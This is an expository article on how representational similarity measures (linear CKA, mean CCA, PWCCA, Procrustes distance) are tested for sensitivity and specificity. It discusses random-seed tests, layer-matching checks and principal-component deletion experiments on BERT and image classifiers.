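# Sensitivity and specificity tests for representational similarity measures

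## What similarity scores measure and what they should react to

A neural network processes an input through layers of neurons, and each neuron produces a number called its activation. A layer's representation of a fixed set of inputs consists of its neurons' activations on those inputs. A representational similarity measure is a formula that takes two representations and gives a single number for how alike they are. Researchers use these scores to compare the layers of a network, to follow a layer through training, to compare architectures, and, in neuroscience, to compare networks with brain recordings. Sensitivity and specificity tests check whether a measure's score changes when a representation loses information that matters and stays roughly the same when only something irrelevant changes.

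The need for such tests grew out of comparisons between networks that differ only in their seed, the number that determines their random starting weights. Such networks usually perform about equally well. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether they also learn the same features or perform alike with very different ones. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) studied this question in image classifiers. They searched for groups of neurons, one in each network, whose activations could be rebuilt as weighted sums of each other's. For most convolutional layers the matching groups were very small, and in deep networks there was almost no match. Wang and colleagues could not tell from their experiments whether the networks had learned different things or this kind of subspace matching was a bad way to measure similarity.

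By 2021, popular similarity measures disagreed on whether changing a network's random seed changes its representation. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, used a variant of canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and judged the later layers of networks trained from different seeds to be "quite diverse". Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) and reported that it matched layers across seeds in convolutional networks where CCA mostly failed. When Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) examined the field in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, it had no evidence independent of the formulas for deciding which measure to believe.

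*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which re-examines the claim that different AI models converge on similar representations, still lists as a known hazard that different similarity measures can lead to qualitatively different conclusions. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) write that the choice among measures is still unsettled after a decade.

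### The representation as a matrix

Take a layer with $p$ neurons and run $n$ inputs through the network. The representation is the matrix $X \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times p}$ whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on input $i$. A row is one input as the layer encodes it, and a column is one neuron's response to the whole collection. BERT base, one of the language models in the 2021 study, has 12 hidden layers of 768 neurons, so each of its layers gives a matrix 768 columns wide. (For convolutional layers, where the activations for one image form a grid, researchers usually flatten or average the grid first.)

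A second layer, or the same layer in another network, gives a matrix $Y \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times q}$ for the same inputs in the same order. The rows of $X$ and $Y$ correspond, but the columns don't, because neuron 12 in one network has no particular partner in the other, and the widths $p$ and $q$ may differ. We therefore can't compare the matrices by subtracting one from the other, and need special formulas instead.

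Two preprocessing steps are standard. Centering subtracts each column's mean, so a neuron with a high but constant activation contributes nothing. Normalization divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm $\lVert X \rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so overall size doesn't affect the comparison.

The choice of inputs can matter more than the similarity formula. Khaous and Wisniewski showed this with speech, where the acoustic arrangement of vowels is known independently of any model. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the pairwise distances in one representation with those in another, to score how well pre-trained speech and audio models and plain spectral features each reproduced that arrangement in fifteen languages. The gap between the models and the spectral features was 0.0545. Changing which vowel categories were compared,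 while keeping their number fixed, moved the gap by 0.146 on average. No similarity formula can correct for this, because the analyst chooses the inputs before applying it.

### Principal components and probes

The singular value decomposition writes a centered representation as

$$X = U \Sigma V^{\top}.$$

The columns of $V$ are the principal components, which are orthogonal directions in the layer's activation space. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and $\sigma_i^2$ is proportional to the variance of the activations along component $i$. The columns of $U$ give each input's position along each component, with the scale removed. Deleting the $k$ smallest components means dropping the last $k$ columns of $V$ and multiplying $X$ by the remaining columns.

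The decomposition shows how much the activations vary along a direction, but not whether that direction is useful. A direction with little variance may carry noise, or it may carry the one distinction that a task depends on. To find out, researchers train a probe. This is a simple classifier, usually linear, that takes the rows of $X$ as input and predicts a label, such as whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The accuracy of a linear probe on new examples indicates how much information about the label a linear classifier can extract from the representation.

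The restriction to linear readers is part of the definition. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, work with a quantity that makes it explicit. For a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors and a label $T$, the usable information in $X$ is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid X),$$

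where $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest cross-entropy loss (the usual penalty for wrong or underconfident predictions) that any predictor in the family can reach, first without access to $X$ and then with it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictors, a representation that encodes the label in a tangled, nonlinear way can hold plenty of information and still score close to zero.

### The four measures

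In what follows $X$ and $Y$ are centered and $p \le q$.

**Linear CKA** takes, for each representation, the $n \times n$ table of dot products between inputs, and computes how far the two tables overlap:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}.$$

The tables of dot products, $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$, don't appear in the formula because their overlap equals $\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2$, the sum of squared dot products between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the corresponding distance is $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$.

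**Mean CCA** finds the weighted sum of neurons in $X$ and the weighted sum of neurons in $Y$ that correlate best with each other, then the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on, and averages the correlations $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_p$:

$$\bar\rho_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \rho_i = \frac{1}{p}\lVert Q_Y^{\top} Q_X \rVert_{*}.$$

Here $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are orthonormal bases for the columns of $X$ and $Y$, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The second form shows that the measure discards how much variance each direction has. An orthonormal basis gives every direction the same length, so a component with a thousandth of the variance counts as much as the largest. A variant called SVCCA drops the smallest components of each representation before running CCA.

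**PWCCA**, the projection-weighted version that Morcos and colleagues introduced, keeps the same correlations but gives more weight to those whose directions account for more of the original activations:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \lvert \langle h_i, x_j \rangle \rvert,$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$ and $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum that CCA found in $X$. The weights come from $X$ alone, so swapping the two representations can change the result.

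**Orthogonal Procrustes distance** rotates or reflects one representation until it lies as close as possible to the other, and reports what remains:

$$d_{\mathrm{Proc}}(X,Y) = \min_{Q^{\top}Q = I} \lVert Y - XQ \rVert_F^2 = \lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^{\top}Y \rVert_{*}.$$

Strictly, this is the squared distance, and it lies between 0 and 2 for normalized matrices. The two representations need the same width, so the narrower matrix can be padded with columns of zeros. (Ding and colleagues put neurons in rows instead of columns. In that layout the last term should be $\lVert AB^{\top} \rVert_*$, but their paper prints $\lVert A^{\top}B \rVert_*$.) The method dates from the 1960s, but neural network researchers largely overlooked it before 2021. Kornblith and colleagues discuss it only in an appendix.

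Each measure is blind by construction to certain changes, and the technical word for this is invariance. All four ignore a constant shift in a neuron's activations once the columns are centered, and all four ignore a reordering of the neurons. They differ on three larger classes of change:

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | no effect | no effect | changes the score |
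| Mean CCA | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| PWCCA | can change the score | no effect | can change the score |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | no effect | no effect after normalization | changes the score |

An invertible linear map is any mixing and stretching of the neurons that another linear map can undo. Rotations and uniform scalings are special cases. For PWCCA, a rotation of $X$ changes the weights $\alpha_i$ because they add up absolute values neuron by neuron, so the weighted average can change even though the correlations stay the same. But if $Y$ is an invertible linear map of $X$, every correlation equals 1, so the weights make no difference and PWCCA, like mean CCA, gives a distance of zero.

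A small example shows how much similarity measures can disagree. Suppose a layer has two neurons and four inputs produce the activations $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. Let $Y$ be the same activations with the second neuron's values multiplied by three. Mean CCA and PWCCA both equal exactly 1, so neither reflects the change. Linear CKA falls to 0.78, and the Procrustes distance between the normalized matrices rises from 0 to 0.21. A linear probe could still produce the same outputs from $Y$ by dividing its weight on the second neuron by three.

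### Why invariances do not settle the choice

For a long time, researchers usually justified a similarity measure by its invariances. The case for ignoring every invertible linear map rests on how the next layer uses the activations. A fully connected layer computes $\sigma(XW + \beta)$ from the activations $X$, its weights $W$ and a bias $\beta$. Replacing $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$, for any invertible $A$, leaves the output unchanged. According to this argument, a map that doesn't change what the network computes shouldn't change the score. Morcos and colleagues considered CCA especially suitable for neural networks for this reason.

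Kornblith and colleagues disagreed for several reasons. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains these networks, learns faster along high-variance directions, so stretching a representation changes how the network trains. The large components also turned out to be stable. When they plotted the test images on the first two principal components of an intermediate layer, networks trained from two different seeds produced similar plots. A score that ignores scale altogether can't distinguish a pair of networks that agree only in their large components from a pair that agree only in their small ones. CCA also stops being informative for layers with more neurons than there are inputs. They concluded that a measure should ignore only rotation and uniform scaling.

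Even rotation can matter. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), gives the example of word embeddings built so that each axis stands for a scale such as bright to dark. If these embeddings are rotated, the axes lose their meaning. The survey concludes that the right notion of equivalence depends on the context.

These arguments are compatible because they concern different things: what a trained network computes, how it came to compute it, and what a person can learn from its axes. In Almudévar and Ortega's framework, choosing a measure's invariances amounts to choosing which family of predictors may use the representations, so two representations that differ for a rigid predictor can be identical for a more flexible one. This explains the dispute fairly well, but researchers still have to decide which predictors matter.

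An invariance specifies which changes must leave the score alone, but not how much the score should move under other changes. For example, linear CKA and normalized Procrustes distance ignore exactly the same transformations but still rank other changes differently. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states that CKA depends on $\sum_i s_i^2$ and Procrustes on $\sum_i s_i$, where $s_i$ are the singular values of $Y^{\top}X$. Because CKA squares these values, the few strongest shared directions make up most of its total. A very high CKA guarantees a low Procrustes error, but at lower CKA values the two measures can disagree, and their invariances cannot determine which is right. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) concludes that a rise in one score does not show convergence in every aspect of the geometry.

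### Grading a measure like a diagnostic test

Ding and colleagues proposed judging similarity measures by their errors rather than by arguments from their formulas. They treat every measure as an implicit answer to a yes-or-no question, whether two representations are "essentially the same, or importantly different", so it can be described in the same terms as a medical test. A medical test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Similarly, a similarity measure is sensitive if its score reacts to changes that alter function, and specific if its score stays stable under changes that don't.

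(The second word has other uses nearby. *Integrated representational signatures strengthen specificity in brains and models* (2025) applies "specificity" to the ability to recognize shared mechanisms and also to separate distinct ones, which covers both halves of the definition used here.)

Sensitivity and specificity describe yes-or-no tests, so applying them to a similarity score requires a cut-off. In their first experiments, Ding and colleagues counted a change as detected when it produced a distance above the average distance between networks from different seeds. We also need an independent way to establish whether two representations differ, just as medicine usually has a separate way to establish who is ill. Without one, we can't distinguish correct detections from false alarms. If two layers are nearly identical according to CKA but far apart according to PWCCA, either CKA has missed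 a real difference or PWCCA has raised a false alarm, and we can't tell which by comparing the scores. The measures' invariances can't settle the question either, because they are assumptions built into the measures being tested.

Ding and colleagues chose function as their outside standard, meaning what a representation supports or what its network does. They measured it by probe accuracy and by the whole model's accuracy on out-of-distribution data (inputs unlike those it was trained on). They began with two changes whose effect on function seemed clear enough. Using a new random seed should matter little, while deleting principal components that a probe relies on should matter a lot. They later replaced these intuitions with measured differences in accuracy.

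Any functional standard is limited, however, because models can differ in accuracy, robustness, reliance on texture or shape, and much else. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) therefore acknowledge in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, that no general ground truth exists, and they distinguish two ways of creating one for a specific test. Grounding by prediction compares the scores with measured differences in the models' outputs, but part of the difference may come from the final classifier rather than the representation. Grounding by design builds groups of models that are expected to differ, for example some trained on correct labels and some on random ones, and checks whether the score is higher within groups than between them. This approach relies on the assumption that the groups do differ internally.

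The sensitivity half of the test is also better justified than the specificity half. If two networks behave differently, and the final classification layer can't account for it, then their representations must differ somewhere, so a measure that registers no difference at any layer has missed something. But two networks can behave identically and still represent their inputs differently, as Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey. Almudévar and Ortega prove a version of this. If two representations contain the same information about the input, they are equally informative about every task that is a deterministic function of the input, but representations that are equally informative about one task can still keep different details that are irrelevant to it. A measure that reacts to a change with no functional effect may therefore be detecting a real difference that doesn't matter for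 the behavior being tested. Calling that reaction an error seems reasonable if the scores are meant for learning about behavior, but less so if they are meant for cataloging internal differences of every kind.

Khaous and Wisniewski have a different objection, that the controls in the 2021 study are internal to the comparison because there is no independent account of how the inputs should be arranged. They offer their vowels as a case where such an account exists. This is a fair description of the controls, since the probe and the similarity score use the same matrix. But probe accuracy doesn't depend on the similarity formula, which is the independence the test needs to detect errors in the formula. The acoustic standard is stronger where it applies, but few domains have anything like it.

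A similarity measure needs to be tested for both sensitivity and specificity, because a useless measure can pass either test alone. Suppose we have 100 pairs of representations, 50 that differ in function and 50 that don't. A measure that returns a distance of zero for every pair has perfect specificity, because it never flags a pair that doesn't differ in function, but it misses all 50 pairs that do. A measure that returns 0 if the two matrices agree to the last decimal place and 1 otherwise catches all 50 functional differences, so its sensitivity is perfect. But it also flags the other 50 pairs, since no two training runs produce identical activations.

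Real measures fall between the extremes of flagging everything and never changing, and where they fall depends on the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off makes any measure more sensitive and less specific. A fair comparison must therefore set the cut-off by the same rule for every measure, or use no cut-off and check how well the scores track function across many pairs. In the first experiments of Ding and colleagues, PWCCA erred toward flagging everything and CKA toward never changing.

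## Testing stability across random seeds

A distance between two representations means little by itself, and a distance of 0.3 under CKA isn't comparable with 0.3 under PWCCA. Ding and colleagues' seed test therefore compares a measure's distances between networks trained from different seeds with its distances between layers of the same network. If the seed matters little and depth matters a lot, a good measure should give a smaller distance between a layer and its counterpart in another network than between that layer and one at a very different depth in its own network.

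### How the test works

The test uses BERT base models, which learn by predicting missing words in ordinary text, a stage known as pretraining. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) had pretrained ten of them for *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, varying both the starting weights and the order of the training text. None of the ten had gone through fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task. The procedure has four steps:

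1. Take two of the models, A and B, and record the activations of all 12 layers of each on the same sentences.
2. For each layer of A, compute the distance to every layer of A and to every layer of B.
3. Do this for five separate pairs of models and average the distances.
4. Compare each layer's distance to its counterpart in B with its distances to the other layers of A.

Writing $A_\ell$ for layer $\ell$ of model A, a measure does well if

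$$d(A_\ell, B_\ell) < d(A_\ell, A_m)$$

whenever layer $m$ is far from layer $\ell$. Ding and colleagues set no exact pass mark for "far". They asked only that the distance to the counterpart be relatively small. The result is therefore easiest to read as a resolution, meaning the number of layers we have to move within one network before the change outweighs a new seed.

They illustrate the outcome with layer 7. Under CKA, layers 4 and 10 of model A are both farther from A's layer 7 than B's layer 7 is, so moving three layers produces a larger distance than changing the seed. Under Procrustes distance, this takes a gap of four to five layers, which is coarse given that layer 7 has only six layers below it and five above. Under PWCCA, no gap is large enough, because B's layer 7 is farther from A's layer 7 than every other layer of A is.

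Despite this failure, PWCCA can tell BERT's layers apart. In ReSi, Klabunde and colleagues tested whether similarity falls as the gap between two layers grows. The test compares layers within one network, so it needs no assumption about seeds. On BERT models fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the rank correlation between similarity and closeness in depth was 1.00 for PWCCA and 0.96 for CKA. PWCCA therefore orders the layers within a BERT network correctly, but it rates a layer as less similar to those of a second network than to any in its own. Ding and colleagues suspect that PWCCA gives too much weight to small, noisy components that layers of one network share and networks from different seeds don't.

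### Matching layers between networks

Two years earlier, Kornblith and colleagues had proposed a related check. They trained ten copies of a small convolutional image classifier from different seeds. For each layer of one network they picked the most similar layer of another, and they counted how often this was the layer in the same position. In the same notation, a measure gets a layer right if

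$$d(A_\ell, B_\ell) < d(A_\ell, B_m) \quad \text{for every } m \neq \ell.$$

The test excluded the final layer of class scores, which left nine layers to choose from, so guessing would succeed 11% of the time. Linear CKA found the right layer in 99.3% of cases, PWCCA in 11.1% and mean CCA in 1.4%. Linear regression, which measures how much of one layer's variance a linear map from the other can explain, succeeded in 45.4%.

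The contrast disappeared when they tested Transformers, the family of architectures that includes BERT. They trained ten Transformer encoders to translate English into German and compared the encoders' 12 sublayers, using activations from four points within each sublayer. Every measure did far better than chance, and PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points.

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) repeated the check and added Procrustes distance, which neither earlier experiment had included. They used ten convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and ten small vision transformers, all image classifiers. The table gives the percentage of layers that each measure matched correctly in the four settings. For the translation encoders, it shows the range over the four points.

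| Measure | Small convolutional network | Translation encoder | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 | not tested | not tested |
| SVCCA | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Procrustes distance | not tested | not tested | 19.2 | 18.3 |
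| Guessing | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

PWCCA's accuracy equals the rate expected from guessing, to the decimal place, on all three kinds of image classifier. A measure that always picked the same layer would get the same scores. Mean CCA does worse than guessing on the small convolutional network, so it must systematically pick wrong layers.

CKA's advantage also depends on the architecture. It correctly matches nearly all layers in convolutional networks but only about a third in the vision transformers. This may be partly due to the networks themselves. If neighboring layers hold nearly the same representation, even a good measure will often pick layer 6 instead of layer 7, which counts as a full error. CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance all passed the very easy test of identifying every layer as most similar to itself within a single network.

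PWCCA passes the matching check on translation encoders and fails the seed test on BERT. The models differ, but the results could conflict even on the same models. Kornblith and colleagues' matching check compares distances between networks with each other, while Ding and colleagues' seed test compares them with distances inside one network. Suppose a measure added 0.5 to every distance between networks. Its matching accuracy wouldn't change, because every candidate layer would get the same increase. In the seed test, though, changing the seed could appear to matter more than moving from the first layer to the last. The matching check tests whether a measure can pair corresponding layers of two networks, so it can miss an exaggerated distance between them that the seed test can detect.

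The matching check is also stricter because it counts only the exact layer as correct, whereas a measure can confuse neighboring layers and still do well on the seed test. This probably explains why Procrustes distance can do moderately well on BERT in the seed test but poorly on image classifiers in the matching check, though none of these studies ran both tests on the same networks.

### Do seeds matter?

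Both tests assume that networks from different seeds have similar representations at the same depth. Ding and colleagues support this by noting that such networks make highly correlated predictions on in-distribution data, meaning new examples of the kind they trained on. They cite *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times on MNLI. In this task, a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples on average. Two models with 84% accuracy would agree on only about 72% if they made their mistakes independently.

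But McCoy and colleagues' main finding was that accuracy could vary widely across seeds on sentences that a model can't classify correctly from shared words alone. One group of examples tested whether a model classifies "the doctor visited the lawyer" as not implying "the lawyer visited the doctor", and accuracy on this group ranged from 0% to 66% depending on the seed.

This evidence doesn't directly cover the seed test, which compares models with different pretraining seeds and no fine-tuning. All 100 models started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the fine-tuning examples. Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of the pretraining seed on the same models that the seed test uses, after fine-tuning them on MNLI. BERT base models that shared a pretraining seed but not a fine-tuning seed gave different predictions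 on 8.5% of the examples, compared with 10.6% for models with different pretraining seeds. Overall accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2%. The premise therefore holds fairly well for pretraining seeds on familiar data, although models with nearly the same accuracy still disagree on about one example in ten.

Pretraining seeds can also change a model's behavior in ways that ordinary accuracy doesn't capture. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compares gender bias in BERT models pretrained from different seeds, measured by how closely a system's matching of pronouns to occupations follows gender patterns. The average score was 0.45. The researchers trained 25 additional pronoun-matching systems on each of several pretrained models to average out the noise from that later stage, and one seed still differed from another by 0.203 (p = 0.009).

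More recent experiments give a similarly divided picture. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained 45 new language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They found highly consistent training dynamics across seeds, apart from some outlier runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked at the same family of models more closely. They compared the probabilities that two models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, assign to each possible next token $s$ (a word or piece of a word) after a text $c$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

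$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\theta'}) = \sum_{s} p_\theta(s \mid c)\, \log \frac{p_\theta(s \mid c)}{p_{\theta'}(s \mid c)}.$$

This measure is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ. Early in training the models became more alike, as all of them learned how common each word is. Between about step 256 and step 2,000 they moved apart again, just as they began to use context. After that the larger models slowly converged, but the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. Predictions of rare tokens ended up farther apart than at the start. The models' average prediction error fell steadily throughout, so networks can become less alike even as they get better at a task.

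These two studies are compatible, because averages such as accuracy or prediction error are stable across seeds, while individual predictions are less stable, particularly for rare words. The finding that larger models converge faster suggests that the premise may be safer at larger scales, but the largest model Fehlauer and colleagues tested had only 410 million parameters.

The evidence against the premise is stronger outside the training distribution. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) separates the effects of the starting weights and the order of the training data, which a single seed usually controls together. Neither affected in-distribution accuracy, but both affected out-of-distribution accuracy about equally, with differences of more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme cases.

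A measure that shows a difference between seeds may therefore be right. Ding and colleagues note that some seeds do change probe accuracy, so the simple test would penalize a measure for detecting a real effect. In later experiments, they found that part of the measures' sensitivity to seeds tracks differences in out-of-distribution accuracy. Klabunde and colleagues reverse the role of the seed in their tests grounded by prediction. The networks differ only in seed, and a measure does well if its scores follow the differences in the networks' outputs.

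### What the test can still show

The seed test requires only that seeds matter less than depth, and for some functions we can check this directly. Ding and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of their BERT base models for QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Probe accuracy depended strongly on the layer and only weakly on the seed. When PWCCA places a network's layer 7 farther from another network's layer 7 than from its own layer 1 or layer 12, it ranks a change with a small effect on the probe above changes with much larger effects. That ranking is wrong for this function, even if the difference between the seeds is real.

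The result for probe accuracy may not hold for other functions. Accuracy on the doctor-and-lawyer sentences is measured for a whole fine-tuned network, so we can't compare layer 4 with layer 10 as we can with probe accuracy. Someone who wants to know which of 100 fine-tuned models will handle those sentences needs a score that detects differences between seeds. Similar probe accuracy also doesn't show that two networks use the same information in the same way. Showing that would require experiments that intervene on their activations.

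Passing the test is also weaker evidence than failing it. A measure must respond to depth to pass, so one that always returns zero would fail. But a measure can pass by relying on only a few large components, if these change from layer to layer and are similar across seeds, as they were in Kornblith and colleagues' image classifiers. CKA may therefore have done well on BERT while ignoring most of the directions in a representation, including directions that a probe needs.

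## Testing sensitivity by deleting principal components

Ding and colleagues tested whether a measure detects the loss of directions that a probe needs. They deleted principal components from a BERT layer, starting with the smallest, and tracked both the probe's accuracy and the distance between the reduced layer and the original. A sensitive measure should give a large distance by the time the probe has lost much of its accuracy.

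### How the deletion test works

The probe's task is SST-2 (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank), which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The networks are BERT base models without fine-tuning, as in the seed test. For one layer and one measure $d$, the test runs as follows:

1. Record the layer's activations on a fixed set of sentences as a centered matrix $X$ with 768 columns.
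2. Delete the $k$ smallest principal components. The result, $X_{-k}$, has $768-k$ columns.
3. Train a new linear probe for SST-2 on the reduced layer and record its accuracy.
4. Compute the distance $d(X, X_{-k})$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with larger values of $k$.
6. Compute the detection threshold $\tau_d$, which is the average distance, under the same measure, between this layer in networks trained from different seeds.
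7. Find the point at which the distance first exceeds the threshold:

$$k_d^{*} = \min\{k : d(X, X_{-k}) > \tau_d\}.$$

The probe's accuracy at $k_d^{*}$ shows how much information had already gone when the measure first registered a change.

The CCA measures have to average over all 768 directions of the original layer, with a correlation of zero for each deleted one. The mean CCA distance then equals $k/768$, the fraction deleted. Every surviving component of $X_{-k}$ also exists in $X$, so its canonical correlation is exactly 1, and averaging over the surviving components alone would give a distance of zero however many were deleted.

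### What the measures detected

In BERT's last layer, the probe started at 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows the state of the layer when each measure's distance crossed its threshold. The counts of remaining components follow from the percentages.

| Measure | Components deleted | Components left | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |
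| Procrustes distance | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

By the time CKA registered a change, the probe had lost 17 of the 30 percentage points that separated it from guessing. It had lost 10 points when Procrustes distance crossed its threshold and 5 when PWCCA did. Ding and colleagues concluded that CKA fails the test. (Their introduction puts the number of components that CKA responds to at ten, which is fewer than the 23 that remain after a 97% deletion.)

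They ran the same comparison on BERT's first layer, where CKA again detected the change only after they deleted almost all components. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they mention in a footnote that layers before the eighth have near-chance accuracy on the probing tasks. Deleting components can barely lower accuracy that is already near chance, so CKA's small distances in the first layer don't show that it missed a loss of sentiment information.

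The test also doesn't specify how large a drop in probe accuracy a measure must detect to pass. All three measures would fail if the required drop were one percentage point and pass if it were 20. This choice doesn't affect the ranking of the measures, but the threshold, the order of deletion and the probe task do.

### The detection threshold

The threshold lets us compare measures whose distances have different scales. But a measure's detection point then depends both on how quickly its distance grows as components are deleted and on how large its distance is between two networks from different seeds. If the distance between seeds doubled and the response to deletion stayed the same, the measure would look less sensitive.

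In this case the mixing probably makes the contrast between PWCCA and CKA look smaller than it is. The seed test showed that PWCCA places different seeds very far apart, so its threshold is high, yet it is the first measure to cross its threshold. CKA is the last, even though its threshold is low compared with its distances between layers.

Using the average seed distance as the threshold is also lenient. If seed distances are spread evenly around their average, half of the comparisons between undamaged networks would exceed it and count as detected changes. A stricter threshold, such as the distance that only 5% of seed pairs exceed, would delay detection for every measure. The delay would be longest for measures whose seed distances vary most, so the ranking of measures could change.

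Whether the seed distance is the right threshold depends on what we are comparing. If we compare two separately trained networks, differences due to the seed can hide any deletion that produces a smaller distance. The 97% figure applies to this case. If we compare one network before and after an edit, there is no seed difference, so CKA drops below 1 as soon as a component with any variance is removed. Even a tiny distance then reflects a real change, although a CKA of 0.999 is easy to misread as proof that nothing changed.

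Ding and colleagues also ran a version without a threshold, in which they correlated each measure's distances with the loss of probe accuracy over 140 reduced copies of a layer. CKA had a lower rank correlation than PWCCA and Procrustes distance in each of layers 8 to 12, so its weakness doesn't come from the threshold alone. In layer 10, CKA reached 0.82 and PWCCA 0.87. The gap between them was largest in layer 12, the last layer, where they reached 0.77 and 0.96. The well-known percentages come from this layer.

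### The order of deletion

Deleting the smallest components first removes the least possible variance for any number of deletions. This order is the hardest for measures that, like CKA, give more weight to directions with more variance (the next section derives this weighting). The 97% figure is therefore close to a worst case for CKA, and other orders can give very different results.

Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, instead deleted components starting with the largest. The test used synthetic representations with a power-law spectrum. Their singular values were $\sigma_i = 100/i$, so the variance of component $i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$, and the first component alone holds about 61% of the variance. Both columns of the table give the similarity between each reduced representation and the original, where 1 means identical.

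| Largest components removed | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.389 |
| 2 | 0.136 | 0.238 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.108 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.055 |

Removing the first principal component lowers CKA from 1 to 0.27. Raju didn't run the opposite deletion, but the formula for CKA shows that deleting every component except the first would only lower it to about 0.96. CKA therefore reacts strongly to the loss of large components and hardly at all to the loss of small ones. Procrustes similarity reacts less to the loss of the first component, and it would fall to about 0.61 if only that component remained.

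Results from trained networks fit this pattern. When Raju kept only the 300 largest components of pretrained encoders, CKA was 0.993 for language and 0.972 for images.

Neither experiment included a probe, so neither shows whether CKA's response was appropriate. A fall to 0.27 would be a correct detection if the largest component carried information that a task needs, but a false alarm if it carried something irrelevant to the task, such as sentence length. Deleting the largest components first tests sensitivity only if we also measure how the deletion affects function.

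Small components can affect CKA if their variance increases. In another synthetic test, Raju used a representation with 512 components, the first 34 of which held 90% of the variance, and added random noise only to the other 478. CKA stayed above 0.999 when the noise was very weak, but fell below 0.95 and eventually approached zero as the noise grew. Deleting small components removes only the little variance they hold, while noise can add any amount. We therefore can't use a deletion test to determine how a measure responds to other changes in the same components.

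### One probe task as a stand-in for function

The verdict on a similarity measure depends as much on the probe curve as on the distance curve. In BERT's last layer, probe accuracy fell by 5 points over the first 55% of deletions, by another 5 up to 85%, and by another 7 up to 97%, so the probe was getting some of its accuracy from components with very little variance. If all the sentiment information had been in the 23 largest components, accuracy would have stayed at 80% throughout. CKA's very small response would then have been correct, and PWCCA's detection at 55% would have been a false positive.

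The same layer could produce either curve, depending on the task. A text's main topic may show up in the largest components, while a fine grammatical distinction may depend on small ones. Ding and colleagues' result shows that CKA can miss a large functional loss, but they used only SST-2 for this test, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

SST-2 probe accuracy is also a narrow measure of function. It measures how well a linear probe can classify sentiment from a single layer of a model that was never trained on sentiment. With no components deleted, the probe on the last layer was 80% accurate, whereas the BERT base models classified 94.6% of SST-2 sentences correctly after fine-tuning. Probe accuracy also doesn't show whether the network itself uses the information in that layer, which a later section discusses.

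A more basic problem is that a measure can do well on the deletion test without responding to function. Mean CCA distance equals the fraction of components deleted, so it rises at the same rate whether the components are useful or useless. Probe accuracy falls as more components are deleted, so any distance that grows with the number of deleted components will track the drop in accuracy. To tell whether a measure responds to lost information or only to the number of lost components, we have to delete useful and useless directions separately.

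### Deleting the directions that a probe uses

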